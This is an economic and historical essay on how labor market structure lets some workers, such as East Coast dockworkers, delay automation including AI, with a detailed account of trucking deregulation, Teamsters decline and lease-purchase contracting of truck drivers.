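# Which workers can slow AI automation, and how that shapes where AI is deployed first

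## What lets workers slow a technology

Workers differ a great deal in what they can do about the automation of their tasks. In the United States, the dockworkers who handle containers on the East and Gulf Coasts have a contract that bars their employers from building a fully automated terminal before October 2030. Most long-haul truckers, who carry much of the same freight inland, have no union contract that could include such a clause. Engineers have built machines that do large parts of both jobs. The two groups differ mostly in labor market structure, which includes who employs the workers in a trade, on what legal terms, how many firms compete, and whether a union or licence covers the work.

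The Luddites, British textile workers of the early nineteenth century, opposed machinery that they feared would take their jobs, and they lost. Workers face a similar problem now because companies sell AI systems that drive, write, code and read medical scans, in trades with very different structures. If workers in one trade can delay such a system and workers in another cannot, then the deployment path, the order in which places, firms and tasks receive an automated system, depends on workers' power as well as on engineering.

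Bivens and Zipperer (2024), economists at the Economic Policy Institute, take the argument about power furthest. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, they blame weak wages since 1979 on employers' power over workers and hardly at all on technology. Their strongest evidence is the late 1990s, when the internet spread and productivity growth jumped, but unemployment fell low enough that wages rose for most workers. That evidence concerns the whole economy, though. Bivens and Zipperer grant that technology can reduce demand for specific jobs, and they rely on growth elsewhere to make up the loss, which does little for workers in the shrinking trade. For a single trade facing a particular machine, it helps to ask what kind of power its workers have and what they can gain with it.

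### Stopping, delaying, conditioning, being paid

A trade can block a machine, delay it for some years, accept it on agreed terms such as a minimum crew, or get its members a share of the gains while the employer decides when to introduce it. The dock agreement, USMX's *Master Contract* (2024), between the United States Maritime Alliance (an employers' group) and the International Longshoremen's Association, has some of each. It bans terminals "devoid of human interaction", delays other new equipment while the two sides settle staffing, sets minimum crews for some cranes, and includes a royalty on containerized cargo that dates from 1960.

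These four cost employers very different amounts, and their value varies from worker to worker. A ten-year delay is nearly as good as a ban for someone close to retirement but does much less for a new recruit. They also happen at different times. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of the politics of AI and work in 33 parliaments, argues that earlier research on automation focused on compensation, which workers fight for after they have already lost something. Governments can also act sooner, before it is clear who will win and who will lose, by steering investment, restricting particular uses or strengthening workers' voice. Stopping, delaying and conditioning mostly belong to this earlier stage. A group that builds its power only after the technology is in use will usually be left bargaining over money.

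### Five questions about a group's power

1. **May it bargain collectively?** Workers with a legal right to a joint contract can write terms about machines into it. Others must rely on persuasion, on legislation, or on quitting. Union density, the share of workers in a trade or country who belong to a union, matters even inside unionized firms, because a non-union competitor can automate first and undercut them.

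2. **Can it stop production?** Position counts for more than numbers here. A chokepoint is a place in production where a few workers can stop a much larger flow of goods or services, and a port is the standard case. The dock contract covers 24,000 employees at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*, and cargo for a large part of the country passes through their hands.

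3. **Does the law require its presence?** An occupational licence is a legal permit without which a person may not do certain work. A human-operator rule is a law or contract clause requiring a person to be present in, or in charge of, an automated system. Workers with this kind of protection need not strike to use it. They can also lose it in an afternoon if a legislature changes the statute.

4. **Can the employer route around it?** A company that cannot automate in one state may start in another, hand the work to a contractor, or leave the field to a new firm with no union. Preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides the rules of a lower one, can remove a local obstacle without the company having to move at all.

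5. **Will voters and officials side with it?** A veto point is a body or procedure, such as a governor, a regulator or a contract clause, that can block a deployment. Officials help by declining to act, too. Presidents of both parties have used the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 to intervene in port disputes. President Biden promised not to, and kept the promise through the dockworkers' three-day strike of 2024, as Labor Notes reported in *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*.

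A single factor can outweigh the others. A union with full bargaining rights and control of a real chokepoint can still lose most of its leverage if its employer can open a non-union subsidiary in a neighbouring state. A trade with no union may resist automation for a long time if its work requires a licence.

### What American law allows

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects private-sector employees who act together to improve their pay and conditions, and an independent federal agency, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), enforces it. *Fair Responses to Unfair Labor Practices*, a law review article, notes that courts have narrowed the right to strike over time. The Act does not cover independent contractors, whom the law treats as separate businesses. No company has to bargain with them as a group, and the Act does not protect them if they stop work together. Treating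 someone as a contractor when they meet the legal test for an employee is called misclassification. How a company classifies its workers can therefore determine whether they can bargain for a clause on automation.

An employer may not fire an employee for joining a protected strike, but it may hire permanent replacements if the strike is over economic issues. A strike to win new contract terms on automation would normally count as economic. According to the NLRB's *Right to strike and picket*, economic strikers who have been permanently replaced get a place on a preferential hiring list when they seek to return, and those who have not been permanently replaced may return at once. The NLRB also says an employer may not permanently replace workers who strike at least partly against an unfair labor practice, meaning a breach of the National Labor Relations Act by the employer. Barring serious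 misconduct, those workers get their jobs back when the strike ends. The risk of permanent replacement is therefore greatest for workers whose jobs are easy to fill, and it grows when a good machine makes replacements easier to find.

A secondary boycott is pressure on a neutral employer to stop dealing with the employer the union has a dispute with. Under US law, a drivers' union fighting a carrier over driverless trucks may picket the carrier, but it may not picket a warehouse to make it turn the carrier's trucks away. The NLRB's *Secondary boycotts (Section 8(b)(4))* describes an exception for "allies": a company that takes on work from a struck employer, which it would not have received without the strike, loses its neutral status, and the union may then picket it too. The exception does not cover the warehouse or a shipper who simply prefers the cheaper service. American unions therefore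 lack the tactic that would work best against an employer who can operate without their labor.

U.S. law gives workers some room to defend work they already do. In *National Woodwork* (1967), a case about carpenters who refused to hang doors cut to size in a factory, the Supreme Court held that Congress had not outlawed strikes and agreements meant to preserve union members' own work. The legal basis for contract clauses against automation comes largely from the distinction between preserving one's own work and attacking a supplier.

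How the NLRB interprets the Act depends on who sits on it. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed a third Republican member, and the board would likely reconsider a series of union-friendly precedents from the Biden years, according to Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*. The board overturned the first in September, ending tests that had given workers some leeway for losing their temper on a picket line (Law360, *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*).

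### The Hicks-Marshall rule

Legal rights do not tell a union how hard it can push before the employer needs fewer of its members. Economists approach that through the elasticity of labor demand, the percentage by which employment falls when wages rise by one percent. Alfred Marshall described what governs it, and John Hicks gave the idea its modern form. Leaving out the minus sign, the rule in the lecture notes of MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) is

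elasticity = (1 − s)σ + sη

Here s is labor's share of total cost. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily an employer can use capital in place of labor. The elasticity of demand for the product, η (eta), is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one percent. The rule assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles the output.

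Each term in the sum is one effect of a wage increase. When wages rise by one percent, the cost of each unit rises by s percent. The price rises by the same percentage, so sales and the number of workers needed both fall by sη percent. The employer also replaces some labor with machines, which cuts the labor in each unit by (1 − s)σ percent.

The figures below are invented, to show how the rule behaves. They are not estimates for any real port or trucking firm.

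| Illustration | s | σ | η | Elasticity | After a 10% wage rise, employment falls by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a small crew, hard to replace | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.19 + 0.05 = 0.24 | 2.4% |
| B: a large workforce, easy to replace | 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6 | 16% |
| A again, after better automation | 0.05 | 2 | 1 | 1.9 + 0.05 = 1.95 | 19.5% |

The small crew can win a large raise and keep nearly all its jobs, while the large workforce would lose about one job in six for the same raise. But if engineers improve the machine that could do the crew's work, raising the ease of substitution, σ, from 0.2 to 2, the crew ends up in a worse position than the large workforce. The crew is still as well organized as before and still makes up a twentieth of the cost.

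A small cost share protects workers only while customers can give up the product (η) more easily than the employer can give up the workers (σ). Raising the share s by a little changes the elasticity of demand for the workers by η − σ times that amount, so once σ passes η, a small share works against them. Textbooks often present a small share as a source of strength, which was one of Marshall's four laws, but the model in St John (2025), *Factor Price Elasticity of Demand*, confirms only the other three.

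A fall in the price of machines affects labor demand separately from an improvement in the machines. In the same lecture notes, the response of labor demand to the price of capital is (1 − s)(σ − η). For the small crew in its original position, this is −0.76, so a 10 percent drop in the price of machines raises demand for the crew by 7.6 percent, because the product gets cheaper, sales grow, and the work still requires the crew. For the large workforce, it is 0.6, so the same price drop cuts employment by 6 percent. A union therefore need not oppose every machine. It has most to fear from machines that do its members' own tasks, and as automation advances, machines that were harmless to its members tend to become able to do those tasks.

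A contract clause against automation limits how an employer may use machines, which keeps the replacement of workers low in practice while the contract lasts. But the gap between what engineers could automate and what the contract permits widens every year, and so does the employer's reward for finding a way around the clause.

### Olson on small groups

A group of workers can use its leverage only if it can get its members to act. Each striker loses pay, but the contract clause a strike wins protects everyone in the trade, including those who kept working. The American economist Mancur Olson built a theory on this mismatch in 1965. If a shared benefit is worth V to the whole group and costs C to get, a member who receives a fraction F of the gain will find it worth paying the entire cost alone when FV is greater than C. That can easily happen in a small group. In a very large one, no member's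 share comes close to covering the cost, everyone would rather somebody else paid, and the group may get nothing.

Suppose a rule would be worth $10 million in total to the workers it covers, and campaigning for it would cost $100,000. If 50 workers share the gain equally, each gets $200,000, so any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still come out $100,000 ahead. If 500,000 workers share it, each gets $20, so none of them would come out ahead by paying for it alone.

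Olson found support for this in the history of American unions, which began small and local, in trades such as printing, shoemaking and building, and reached the large steel and car plants late. He argued that large national unions lasted mainly because membership and support for strikes were largely compulsory. Some also offered members-only benefits. The railroad brotherhoods, for example, offered insurance when accident rates were high and many insurers would not cover railroad workers. A very large and scattered trade like long-haul trucking would need a similar arrangement, and truckers had one until their union declined.

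Oliver and Marwell, in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, argue that Olson is right if the cost of providing a benefit grows with the number of people who share it. If the cost hardly grows, a larger group does better because it has more resources and is more likely to contain a critical mass of members who care intensely. Esteban and Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, assume that each person's burden from lobbying rises faster than the effort put in. When the burden rises at least as fast as the square of the effort, larger groups are more effective, even if the prize must be divided among the members. Suppose a campaign needs 100 hours and each person's burden is the square of the hours given. Ten people giving ten hours each bear a total burden of 1,000, while a hundred people giving one hour each bear 100.

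This objection seems largely right for lobbying. Campaigning for a bill that requires a human in the cab costs roughly the same whether the bill covers a thousand drivers or a million, and a million drivers have more votes. A strike, however, costs more with every worker who walks out, in both lost wages and strike pay. A big, dispersed trade should therefore do better by lobbying than by striking.

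### Why a group might refuse the money

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, argue that groups block a technology when they expect it to take away their political power. A group strong enough to block a productive technology could otherwise let it in and tax the gains, but it may be unable to collect once its power is gone. They observe that people who lose only income, such as the Luddites, have seldom stopped a major economic change.

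Their model has a ruling monopolist who faces a rival with a better technology. If the monopolist blocks the rival, it stays in power with probability q. If it lets the rival in, it stays in power with a lower probability, k (the paper uses s, which already stands for labor's cost share above). Holding power brings in T from taxing citizens, and R from taxing the rival if the rival is there. The old monopoly earns a profit Π, and blocking costs C. The monopolist blocks when

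(q − k)T + Π − kR > C

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that T = 10, Π = 4, R = 6 and C = 1. If power is safe either way, q and k both equal 1, the left side is −2, and the monopolist welcomes the machine and taxes it. If letting the rival in cuts the chance of staying in power to one half (k = 1/2), the left side becomes 5 + 4 − 3 = 6, and the monopolist blocks the machine, even though the machine and its profits are the same as before.

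Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why some European states built more railways than others. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of track and Germany 5,856, while the Russian empire had 501 and the Habsburg empire 1,357. Landowners stood to lose income from industry in all four places. Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation, which they call speculative, is that landowners in Britain and Germany expected to keep their political position and let industry come, while rulers and landowners in the two empires feared losing theirs and obstructed it. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002) narrows the claim, arguing that elites are likely to block change only when political competition is limited and their own power is under threat.

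The theory fits landlords better than crane operators because it assumes an incumbent who controls the state and can tax whoever displaces it. A union cannot tax, and if the machine belongs to a firm that employs none of the union's members, the union has nobody to bargain with for a share. Workers then have reason to resist simply because they would lose income, even if nobody's political standing is threatened. Acemoglu and Robinson briefly allow for this when they mention limits on the available taxes, and Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in a handbook chapter on institutions and growth, discuss economic losers in their own section, alongside political losers.

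Still, part of the idea applies to unions. A union can collect payments as long as its members can stop work. One would therefore expect it to accept money for machines that leave a workforce in place but refuse machines that replace everyone on site, since nobody would be left to strike if the payments stopped. The dockworkers' royalty on containers and their ban on fully automated terminals fit that pattern, though fear of losing wages could also explain the ban.

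## How deregulation broke the truckers' union, 1935 to 2000

From the 1940s to the 1970s, most of the drivers who hauled freight for hire between American cities belonged to the International Brotherhood of Teamsters, and by the mid-1960s they earned about as much as auto and steel workers. Long-haul drivers are hard to organize because there are hundreds of thousands of them, they work alone, and few share a workplace. Olson's argument about large groups implies that they would have a weak union or none. They owed much of their success to the federal government, which kept cheaper competitors off the road for 45 years.

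### Trucking under the Interstate Commerce Commission

During the Depression, farmers and other people short of money took up hauling freight, and rates collapsed. Congress responded with the Motor Carrier Act of 1935, which put interstate trucking under the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the agency that already regulated the railroads.

*Paying the Toll* (Belzer 1994) describes the rules. A company that wanted to carry goods for the public had to convince the ICC that shippers needed a service existing carriers could not provide. Its licence tied it to particular routes, some of which made trucks pass through a "gateway" city off the direct road. Carriers set their rates together in rate bureaus, which were immune from antitrust law. They had to file the rates with the ICC and charge what they had filed, which made it hard to win business by cutting prices. Contract carriers, which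 served particular shippers under private agreements, could have at most eight customers each. The economic rules did not cover private fleets, the trucks a manufacturer or retailer runs to move its own goods, or trucks carrying raw farm produce.

The ICC maintained that it approved more than 80 percent of the applications it received. *Paradox of Regulated Trucking* (1977), published in the policy magazine Regulation, pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with the huge sums firms paid for one another's licences. *An Economic Assessment of Surface Freight Transportation Deregulation* (Rose, 1988) cites an average price of $500,000 in the mid-1970s and $15,000 by 1982, after the rules had changed. Firms would not have paid so much for existing licences if the ICC had freely granted equivalent ones, so the approvals cannot have let newcomers compete much with established firms.

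The closed market benefited the union as well as the owners. A carrier that agreed to higher wages could recover the money by charging customers more, since its rivals were paying the same increase and no nonunion firm could get a licence to undercut them.

### Hoffa's terminals and the one contract

The industry that grew up under these rules relied heavily on less-than-truckload freight, in which carriers combine small shipments from many customers. *Technological Innovation and the Trucking Industry* (Belzer 2001) puts the typical shipment at about 1,000 pounds, against more than 25,000 for a truckload, which fills the trailer and goes straight to its destination. Small shipments have to pass through terminals, where dockworkers sort them onto other trucks. According to *The Big Rig*, a Labor Notes review of the sociologist Steve Viscelli's book on trucking, the docks gave workers at the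 same company a place to meet and act together, which truckers otherwise lacked. Stopping work at a terminal also stopped the freight of everyone who shipped through it.

The Teamsters learned to use terminals to spread from city to city. In 1934 the union's drivers in Minneapolis fought a strike that grew into a general strike. *The Window of Opportunity in Trucking* (Phenomenal World, 2026) reports that Farrell Dobbs, one of the strike's leaders, later taught the method to the young Jimmy Hoffa. Union drivers would arrive at a terminal in the next city, withhold their freight, and picket the nonunion facilities until the workers there organized. That city then became the base for reaching the next. Much of this was secondary boycotting, which Congress restricted in 1947, and some of it was illegal in other ways. Meyerson (2022), a journalist at the *American Prospect*, reports that no intercity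 truckers belonged to a union in 1933 and that 80 percent were Teamsters by 1948.

Hoffa became president of the union in 1957 and spent the next seven years arguing for a single national contract. He had to persuade local unions to give up their own agreements, and employers that the 1935 Act would let them pass on the cost without losing business to cheaper firms. The resulting National Master Freight Agreement of 1964, by Meyerson's count, covered 800 companies and about 450,000 drivers, close to half of all truckers in the country.

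The agreement brought wages in different regions closer together. Hoffa held pay down in some places to bring it up in others, and the gains were largest in the Southeast, where drivers had earned least. Many carriers that had not signed it copied its terms. Belzer argues that since companies could no longer compete by paying less, they had to compete on efficiency and service quality.

The contract covered less-than-truckload carriers best, and this weakness was visible well before Congress acted. Rose finds that the number of workers under it fell throughout the 1970s as shippers moved freight to cheaper truckload carriers and to their own fleets.

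### What the 1980 Act changed

The ICC began to relax its rules in 1977, and by 1979 it was approving 98 percent of applications. Inflation had made high freight rates a political problem, and President Carter and Senator Edward Kennedy wanted to lower them. Alfred Kahn, Carter's adviser on inflation, said, "I'd love the Teamsters to be worse off." Large shippers such as Sears and DuPont supported looser rules, as did many owner-operators, who drove their own trucks and could not get into the regulated trade.

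The union had few allies left. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, had expelled it for corruption, and its members had little experience of political campaigning. Its last attempt to stop the bill led to the conviction of Roy Williams, a Teamster vice president who went on to lead the union, and Allen Dorfman, who worked with its pension fund. A jury found that they had conspired to bribe Howard Cannon, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, with an offer of Las Vegas land. Cannon denied the allegations, and prosecutors never indicted him. The House passed the Motor Carrier Act of 1980 by 367 votes to 13, and the Senate by 70 to 20.

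Under the Act a new carrier had to show only that it was fit and insured and that its service would have a "useful public purpose". It no longer had to show that existing firms were failing to meet a need. Carriers could move their rates up or down within a set range without filing a new tariff. Gateways and the eight-customer limit disappeared. From 1984 the rate bureaus could no longer agree on the price of a shipment that a single carrier handled from start to finish.

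The number of interstate carriers grew first, from 16,000 in 1975 to more than 33,000 in 1985, by Rose's count. (In 2025 the federal register listed more than 580,000 with at least one tractor, according to Phenomenal World, and over 90 percent of registered carriers had fewer than ten trucks.) Prices then fell, with real revenue per ton-mile dropping between 1978 and 1984 by 14 percent for the largest common carriers, which serve the general public, and by 24 percent for contract carriers, which haul truckloads.

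Union carriers could not match those prices. Nonunion wages were 25 to 35 percent lower, by Rose's figures, and labor accounted for about 60 percent of operating costs, so a nonunion firm's total costs would have been 15 to 21 percent below those of a union rival with the same trucks, fuel and routes.

The Hicks-Marshall rule shows how open entry weakened the union. It gives the elasticity of labor demand as (1 − s)σ + sη, where s is labor's share of costs, σ is how easily machines can replace labor, and η is how strongly a carrier's customers respond to its prices. With labor at 60 percent of costs, s is 0.6. Suppose σ was 0.2, because no machine could yet replace a driver, and η was 1 for a union carrier while the market was closed. The elasticity is then 0.08 + 0.6 = 0.68, so a 10 percent raise eliminates about 7 percent of the jobs. Open entry let shippers switch to nonunion carriers,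 which raised η but left σ alone, since the technology of driving a truck had not changed. If η rose to 4, the elasticity became 0.08 + 2.4 = 2.48, and the same raise would eliminate about a quarter of the jobs. The values for σ and η are made up, but any rise in η makes a raise eliminate more jobs and so reduces the union's leverage.

The new firms mostly went into truckload freight, because it needs no terminals. A carrier could start up with "a telephone and a truck", as Belzer put it in 2001. The old common carriers had hauled both full trailers and small shipments, but they lost the full trailers to the new firms. Falling truckload rates also led shippers to send full trailers where they might once have sent several smaller lots through a terminal. Less-than-truckload service now makes up only 10 to 15 percent of for-hire freight by volume. The union had grown by controlling terminals,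 and most freight no longer passed through them.

Many union companies closed. By the Teamsters' count, carriers that had employed 48 percent of general-freight workers had gone out of business by 1993. In the early 1980s a third of the union's truck drivers were on long-term layoff, according to FreightWaves' *Why most of America's 2 million long-haul truck drivers aren't unionized*, and the drivers who lost their jobs were nearly always rehired by nonunion firms. Some of the largest union carriers set up nonunion subsidiaries. The Teamsters accepted a wage freeze in the 1982 agreement and lower pay for new hires and part-timers in 1985. The main employers' association bargained for about 400 carriers in 1979, 284 in 1982 and about 35 in 1985.

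In 1959 Hoffa boasted that he could halt most of the country's transportation. In 1994 Ron Carey, the Teamsters' president, called a national strike against the companies under the Master Freight Agreement, which by then directly covered about 120,000 workers. The *Los Angeles Times* wrote that "the public hardly noticed". Phenomenal World describes the strike as more effective than that, though it led to a mixed contract. Most of the struck companies were less-than-truckload carriers, and by 1994 a great deal of freight moved without them.

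### What happened to drivers' pay

Economists have studied truckers' wages closely because trucking is an unusually good test of the idea that unions can take a share of the profits their employers earn when they are protected from competition. They call such gains rents, meaning pay or profit above what it takes to keep workers or capital in a trade.

*Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation* (Rose, 1987) examined whether Teamsters had shared in the rents from trucking regulation. If they had, their pay should have fallen once competition removed the rents, while other drivers' pay should have hardly changed. As this predicts, the premium that union drivers earned over nonunion drivers fell from 50 percent to less than 30 percent, which cost union drivers between $950 million and $1.6 billion a year. Nonunion drivers, and truck drivers outside the regulated industry, had apparently received no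 significant share of the rents. Owners had also received rents. *The Incidence of Regulatory Rents in the Motor Carrier Industry* (Rose, 1985) found that trucking firms' share prices fell on news of deregulation by amounts that imply a loss of 8 to 19 percent of each firm's value.

Hirsch (1988), in *Trucking Regulation, Unionization, and Labor Earnings*, found similar results using 1973 to 1985 data from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. Union drivers' hourly earnings fell after deregulation, while nonunion drivers' earnings moved much like those of nonunion machine operators and similar workers across the economy. The gap between union and nonunion drivers narrowed mainly in the part of trucking that the ICC had regulated, as the rent theory predicts.

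Hirsch later attributed part of the remaining premium to driver quality, arguing that union firms paid more and hired better drivers. *Trucking Deregulation and Labor Earnings* (1993) uses 96 monthly surveys from 1983 to 1990, and its estimates that follow the same drivers over time give a much smaller premium than a comparison of different drivers does.

State regulation provided a further test, because most states kept regulating trucking inside their borders after 1980, until a federal law preempted their rules on January 1, 1995. *Union Wage Premiums Following Intrastate Deregulation* (Trick and Peoples 2010) cites evidence that rates within Texas, a strictly regulated state, were 40 percent higher than comparable interstate rates. Trick and Peoples expected the union premium at for-hire carriers to drop after 1995 toward the level in private fleets, which the state rules had not protected,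 and their results support this.

Belzer's findings seem to contradict this. Using the financial reports of large general-freight carriers, Belzer found that the union pay advantage grew from 14.1 percent in 1977 to 24.3 percent in 1990. Average earnings fell by 19.6 percent at union firms and 28.6 percent at nonunion ones. After allowing for the type of freight, length of haul, market share, profits and location, a Teamster contract was associated with an extra $2,119 a year per employee in 1977 and $4,876 in 1990, both in 1982 dollars. Henrickson and Wilson also used company data in *Compensation, Unionization, and Deregulation in the Motor Carrier Industry* (2008) and found that deregulation had a very small effect on pay at surviving union firms and a much larger one at nonunion firms.

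Part of the disagreement arises because company data for 1990 leave out the union carriers that had failed by then, while a household survey still reaches their former drivers. The two sources also measure pay differently. Company records include benefits, which the Teamsters defended well, and unpaid waiting time lowers a driver's annual earnings without changing the rate per mile. *What Are Over-the-Road Truckers Paid For* (Burks and Guy, 2012) offers the most useful reconciliation by separating long-distance drivers by type of carrier. After 1980, the union premium held up and union coverage declined slowly in less-than-truckload, but both fell sharply in truckload. An average over the two can therefore show the premium holding up or falling, depending on which firms and drivers are in the sample.

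Estimates of the overall fall in pay also vary widely. Engel (1998), in *Competition drives the trucking industry*, reports that real hourly earnings fell 40 percent between 1978 and 1996, against 13 percent for all private-sector workers. Belzer finds that annual earnings fell 27 percent between 1978 and 1990. Belman and Monaco (2001), in *The Effects of Deregulation, De-Unionization, Technology, and Human Capital on the Work*, find a 21 percent fall between 1973 and 1995. The estimates differ partly because of their starting years, since truckers' real wages rose during the 1970s and were close to their peak in 1978. They also differ because of the unit of pay. Engel reports that compensation per mile fell 44 percent between 1977 and 1987, but a driver who covers more miles in a year loses less than that in annual pay.

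Average driver pay also falls when jobs move from union to nonunion drivers, even if neither group's wage scale changes. Suppose nonunion drivers earn 100 throughout, with the other figures rounded from Rose and Hirsch. If 60 percent of drivers are in the union and earn a 50 percent premium, the average is 130. If the premium drops to 30 percent and the union keeps its members, the average is 118. If membership also drops to 25 percent, the average is 107.5, which is 17 percent below the start. Roughly half of that fall comes from cuts to union pay and half from the shift to nonunion jobs. A study that follows only union wages will miss the effect of that shift.

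The raw figures don't show how much deregulation was to blame. Belman and Monaco attribute one-third of the 21 percent fall to it, about 7 points, and more than two-thirds to forces that lowered blue-collar pay everywhere, which they measure using manufacturing wages. They also find that deregulation hurt nonunion drivers more than union ones, which conflicts with Rose and Hirsch's findings and is closer to Belzer's. Belman and Monaco's estimate of the effect's size is the most helpful one here because it compares truckers with similar workers over the same years.

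### Counting union truckers

Writers on trucking give very different figures for how many drivers used to be unionized, often without saying which drivers they mean. American Compass' *How deregulation of trucking has failed truckers* reports that the Teamsters' share of truckers fell from 70 percent to about 5 percent. Other writers put the starting share at 90 or 50 percent.

| Source | Who is counted | Before the 1980 Act | After |
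|---|---|---|---|
| Phenomenal World | Long-haul drivers in the 1950s; all transportation and warehousing workers now | about 90% | 13–14% |
| American Compass | "Truckers", represented by the Teamsters | 70% | about 5% |
| Meyerson | "Truckers" | 57% (1980) | 10% (about 2000) |
| FreightWaves | All truckers | about 50% | under 20% |
| Engel | For-hire drivers; all truckers in 1996 | 62% (1973) | 30% (1984), 23% (1996) |
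| Trick and Peoples | For-hire drivers | 55.8% | 24.9% (1995) |
| Trick and Peoples | Private-fleet drivers | 34.2% | 17.2% (1995) |
| Belzer | Employees of large general-freight carriers, including UPS | 88% (1977) | 65% (1990) |

The 90 percent figure may well be right for long-haul drivers in the union's best years, but it isn't comparable to the 13 or 14 percent figure, which includes warehouse workers and many others who never drive a truck. The 70 percent figure is too high for all truckers on the eve of deregulation. In household surveys, union density was 56 percent among for-hire drivers and 34 percent in private fleets, so the average for the two groups must be below 70 percent. Trick and Peoples' largest yearly samples contain 652 for-hire drivers and 1,724 from private fleets. If the mix was similar before 1980, about 40 percent of all truckers belonged to a union then, and about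 19 percent did in 1995.

Even the survey figure of 30 percent for 1984 is shaky. It matches an estimate that Belzer reprints from that year's May survey, which included only 79 for-hire drivers. The twelve monthly surveys for 1984 together included more than a thousand, and they give 37.5 percent. The for-hire series as a whole, which fell from about 60 percent in the 1970s to 25 percent by 1990, is based on much larger samples and is the best guide to what happened in the trade the ICC had regulated.

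### The case for deregulation

Shippers, and probably consumers, gained a good deal. Real trucking rates fell by nearly 20 percent between 1975 and 1985. According to Engel, the nation's freight bill across all kinds of transport fell from 7.6 percent of GDP in 1980 to 6 percent in 1996, though the rules for railroads and other things also changed. The old system had wasted fuel and labor on roundabout routes and empty return trips. Rose's review did not find the decline in service to small towns that opponents of the Act had predicted, and fatal accidents per truck mile kept falling through the 1980s.

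The protected jobs had not been open to everyone, either. According to FreightWaves, getting hired often took a family connection, and women and ethnic minorities had a harder time. Peoples, Trick's co-author, reports that discriminatory hiring in the well-paid long-distance jobs declined once companies had to compete. There were also more jobs, though fewer of them were union jobs.

Belzer objects that most of the saving came out of workers' pay. A Brookings Institution study estimated shippers' gains at $4.78 billion a year in 1977 dollars, 83 percent of it from lower rates and the rest from faster service. Belzer treats the 83 percent as a transfer from trucking employees, but lower rates can also come from lower profits or shorter routes, and owners did lose a lot. Belzer also counts the entire fall in trucking pay since 1978, which was $54,279 per worker by 1990. Subtracting what manufacturing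 workers lost over the same years reduces that to $39,157. Rose's estimate of the union wages lost because of deregulation is far lower, between $990 million and $1.8 billion a year in 1986 dollars. Adjusted for inflation, that is roughly a tenth to a quarter of the Brookings figure, although it leaves out any losses to nonunion drivers.

Deregulation probably made the country richer, but a substantial part of the gains, though not most, came at drivers' expense. Congress could have used some of the gains to compensate drivers, but it did very little of that.

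### How much of the union's fall did deregulation cause?

Union membership was falling across the private sector in these years, and the recessions of 1980 and 1981–82 hit trucking just as the new carriers arrived. Engel concludes that nobody can say how many of the job losses between 1979 and 1983 came from each. Private fleets can help show the longer trend, because the ICC never controlled their entry or rates.

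From just before deregulation to 1995, union density fell by 31 points among for-hire drivers and by 17 points in private fleets. If for-hire density had fallen by 17 points without deregulation, it would have been 39 percent in 1995, so the Act would account for 14 of the 31 points. But private fleets started with a lower density, and their 17-point drop cut it in half. If for-hire density had also halved without deregulation, it would have been 28 percent, only 3 points above the actual figure.

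The larger estimate seems closer to the truth, because deregulation affected private fleets too. The Act let them haul other companies' freight, and a manufacturer with union drivers could now replace them with a cheap truckload carrier, so the Act probably caused some of the decline in private fleets. The timing also supports the larger estimate, since most of the for-hire decline came within a few years of 1980. But the union would probably have lost a large part of its membership by 1995 even under the old rules, because coverage under the master contract was shrinking throughout the 1970s.

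Deregulation need not break a union. Congress loosened the rules for railroads in 1980 too, yet rail workers' real hourly earnings rose by 20 percent between 1975 and 1985, although the largest railroads cut jobs by about 8 percent a year after 1980. Rose credits the rail unions' long-standing political and economic power, the railroads' better finances after deregulation, and the lack of any serious threat from new nonunion competitors. Entering the rail business is harder than entering trucking because a new railroad needs track.

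The same difference exists within trucking. Less-than-truckload carriers need a network of terminals, and in 1991 about 70 percent of the large ones were still unionized, compared with 24 percent of the large truckload carriers. By 2001 Belzer described truckload carriers as almost entirely nonunion. Driverless trucks would later be built for the long point-to-point highway runs that truckload carriers make.

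## How contractor status keeps truckers from acting together

Many of the truckload carriers that grew up after 1980 hired nonunion drivers. They also leased trucks to drivers and signed them up as independent contractors, which left those drivers without bargaining rights.

### Leasing a truck from the company that supplies the loads

The sociologist Steve Viscelli studied the arrangement in *The Big Rig* (2016). He trained as a driver, worked six months for a truckload company, and interviewed more than 100 drivers and some owners and managers. Most of the contractors hoped to get far enough ahead to slow down one day. According to Labor Notes' account of the book, the vast majority were no closer to that years later, and some were in debt.

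Viscelli's *Expert Report on the Similarities of KLLM Transport Services Lease-operators* (2018), written for drivers who were suing a refrigerated carrier, separates two groups that people often confuse. An independent owner-operator controls the truck and holds a federal licence to sell freight service to the public. A lease-operator pays most of a truck's costs but works under a carrier's licence, and the carrier typically finds and prices all the loads. Right after deregulation, carriers turned to existing owner-operators, many of them farm haulers, to escape union wages and the risk of owning trucks in a volatile market. By the mid-1980s that supply was shrinking, and carriers increasingly created their own contractors by leasing trucks to drivers.

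The usual form of contracting is the lease-purchase, in which the driver rents a truck from the carrier with the prospect of buying it at the end of the lease. The federal Truck Leasing Task Force's *Findings on Common Leasing Arrangements Available to Drivers of Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2025) describes how newcomers enter these leases. Some carriers train recruits for a commercial driver's licence, which leaves the recruits in debt, then offer to forgive the debt if they lease a truck. The carrier helps with the paperwork that turns the recruit into a business. The recruit signs a lease of three to five years and a second contract to haul for that carrier, usually without a chance to take either home to read.

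From then on the driver pays for the truck, the insurance, the fuel and most or all repairs. The carrier sets the pay rate and often decides where the driver must buy fuel and get repairs done. It takes what the driver owes out of each paycheck. In a week with long waits or a breakdown, the deductions can exceed the pay. The driver then starts the next week owing the carrier money, which drivers call "going in the hole".

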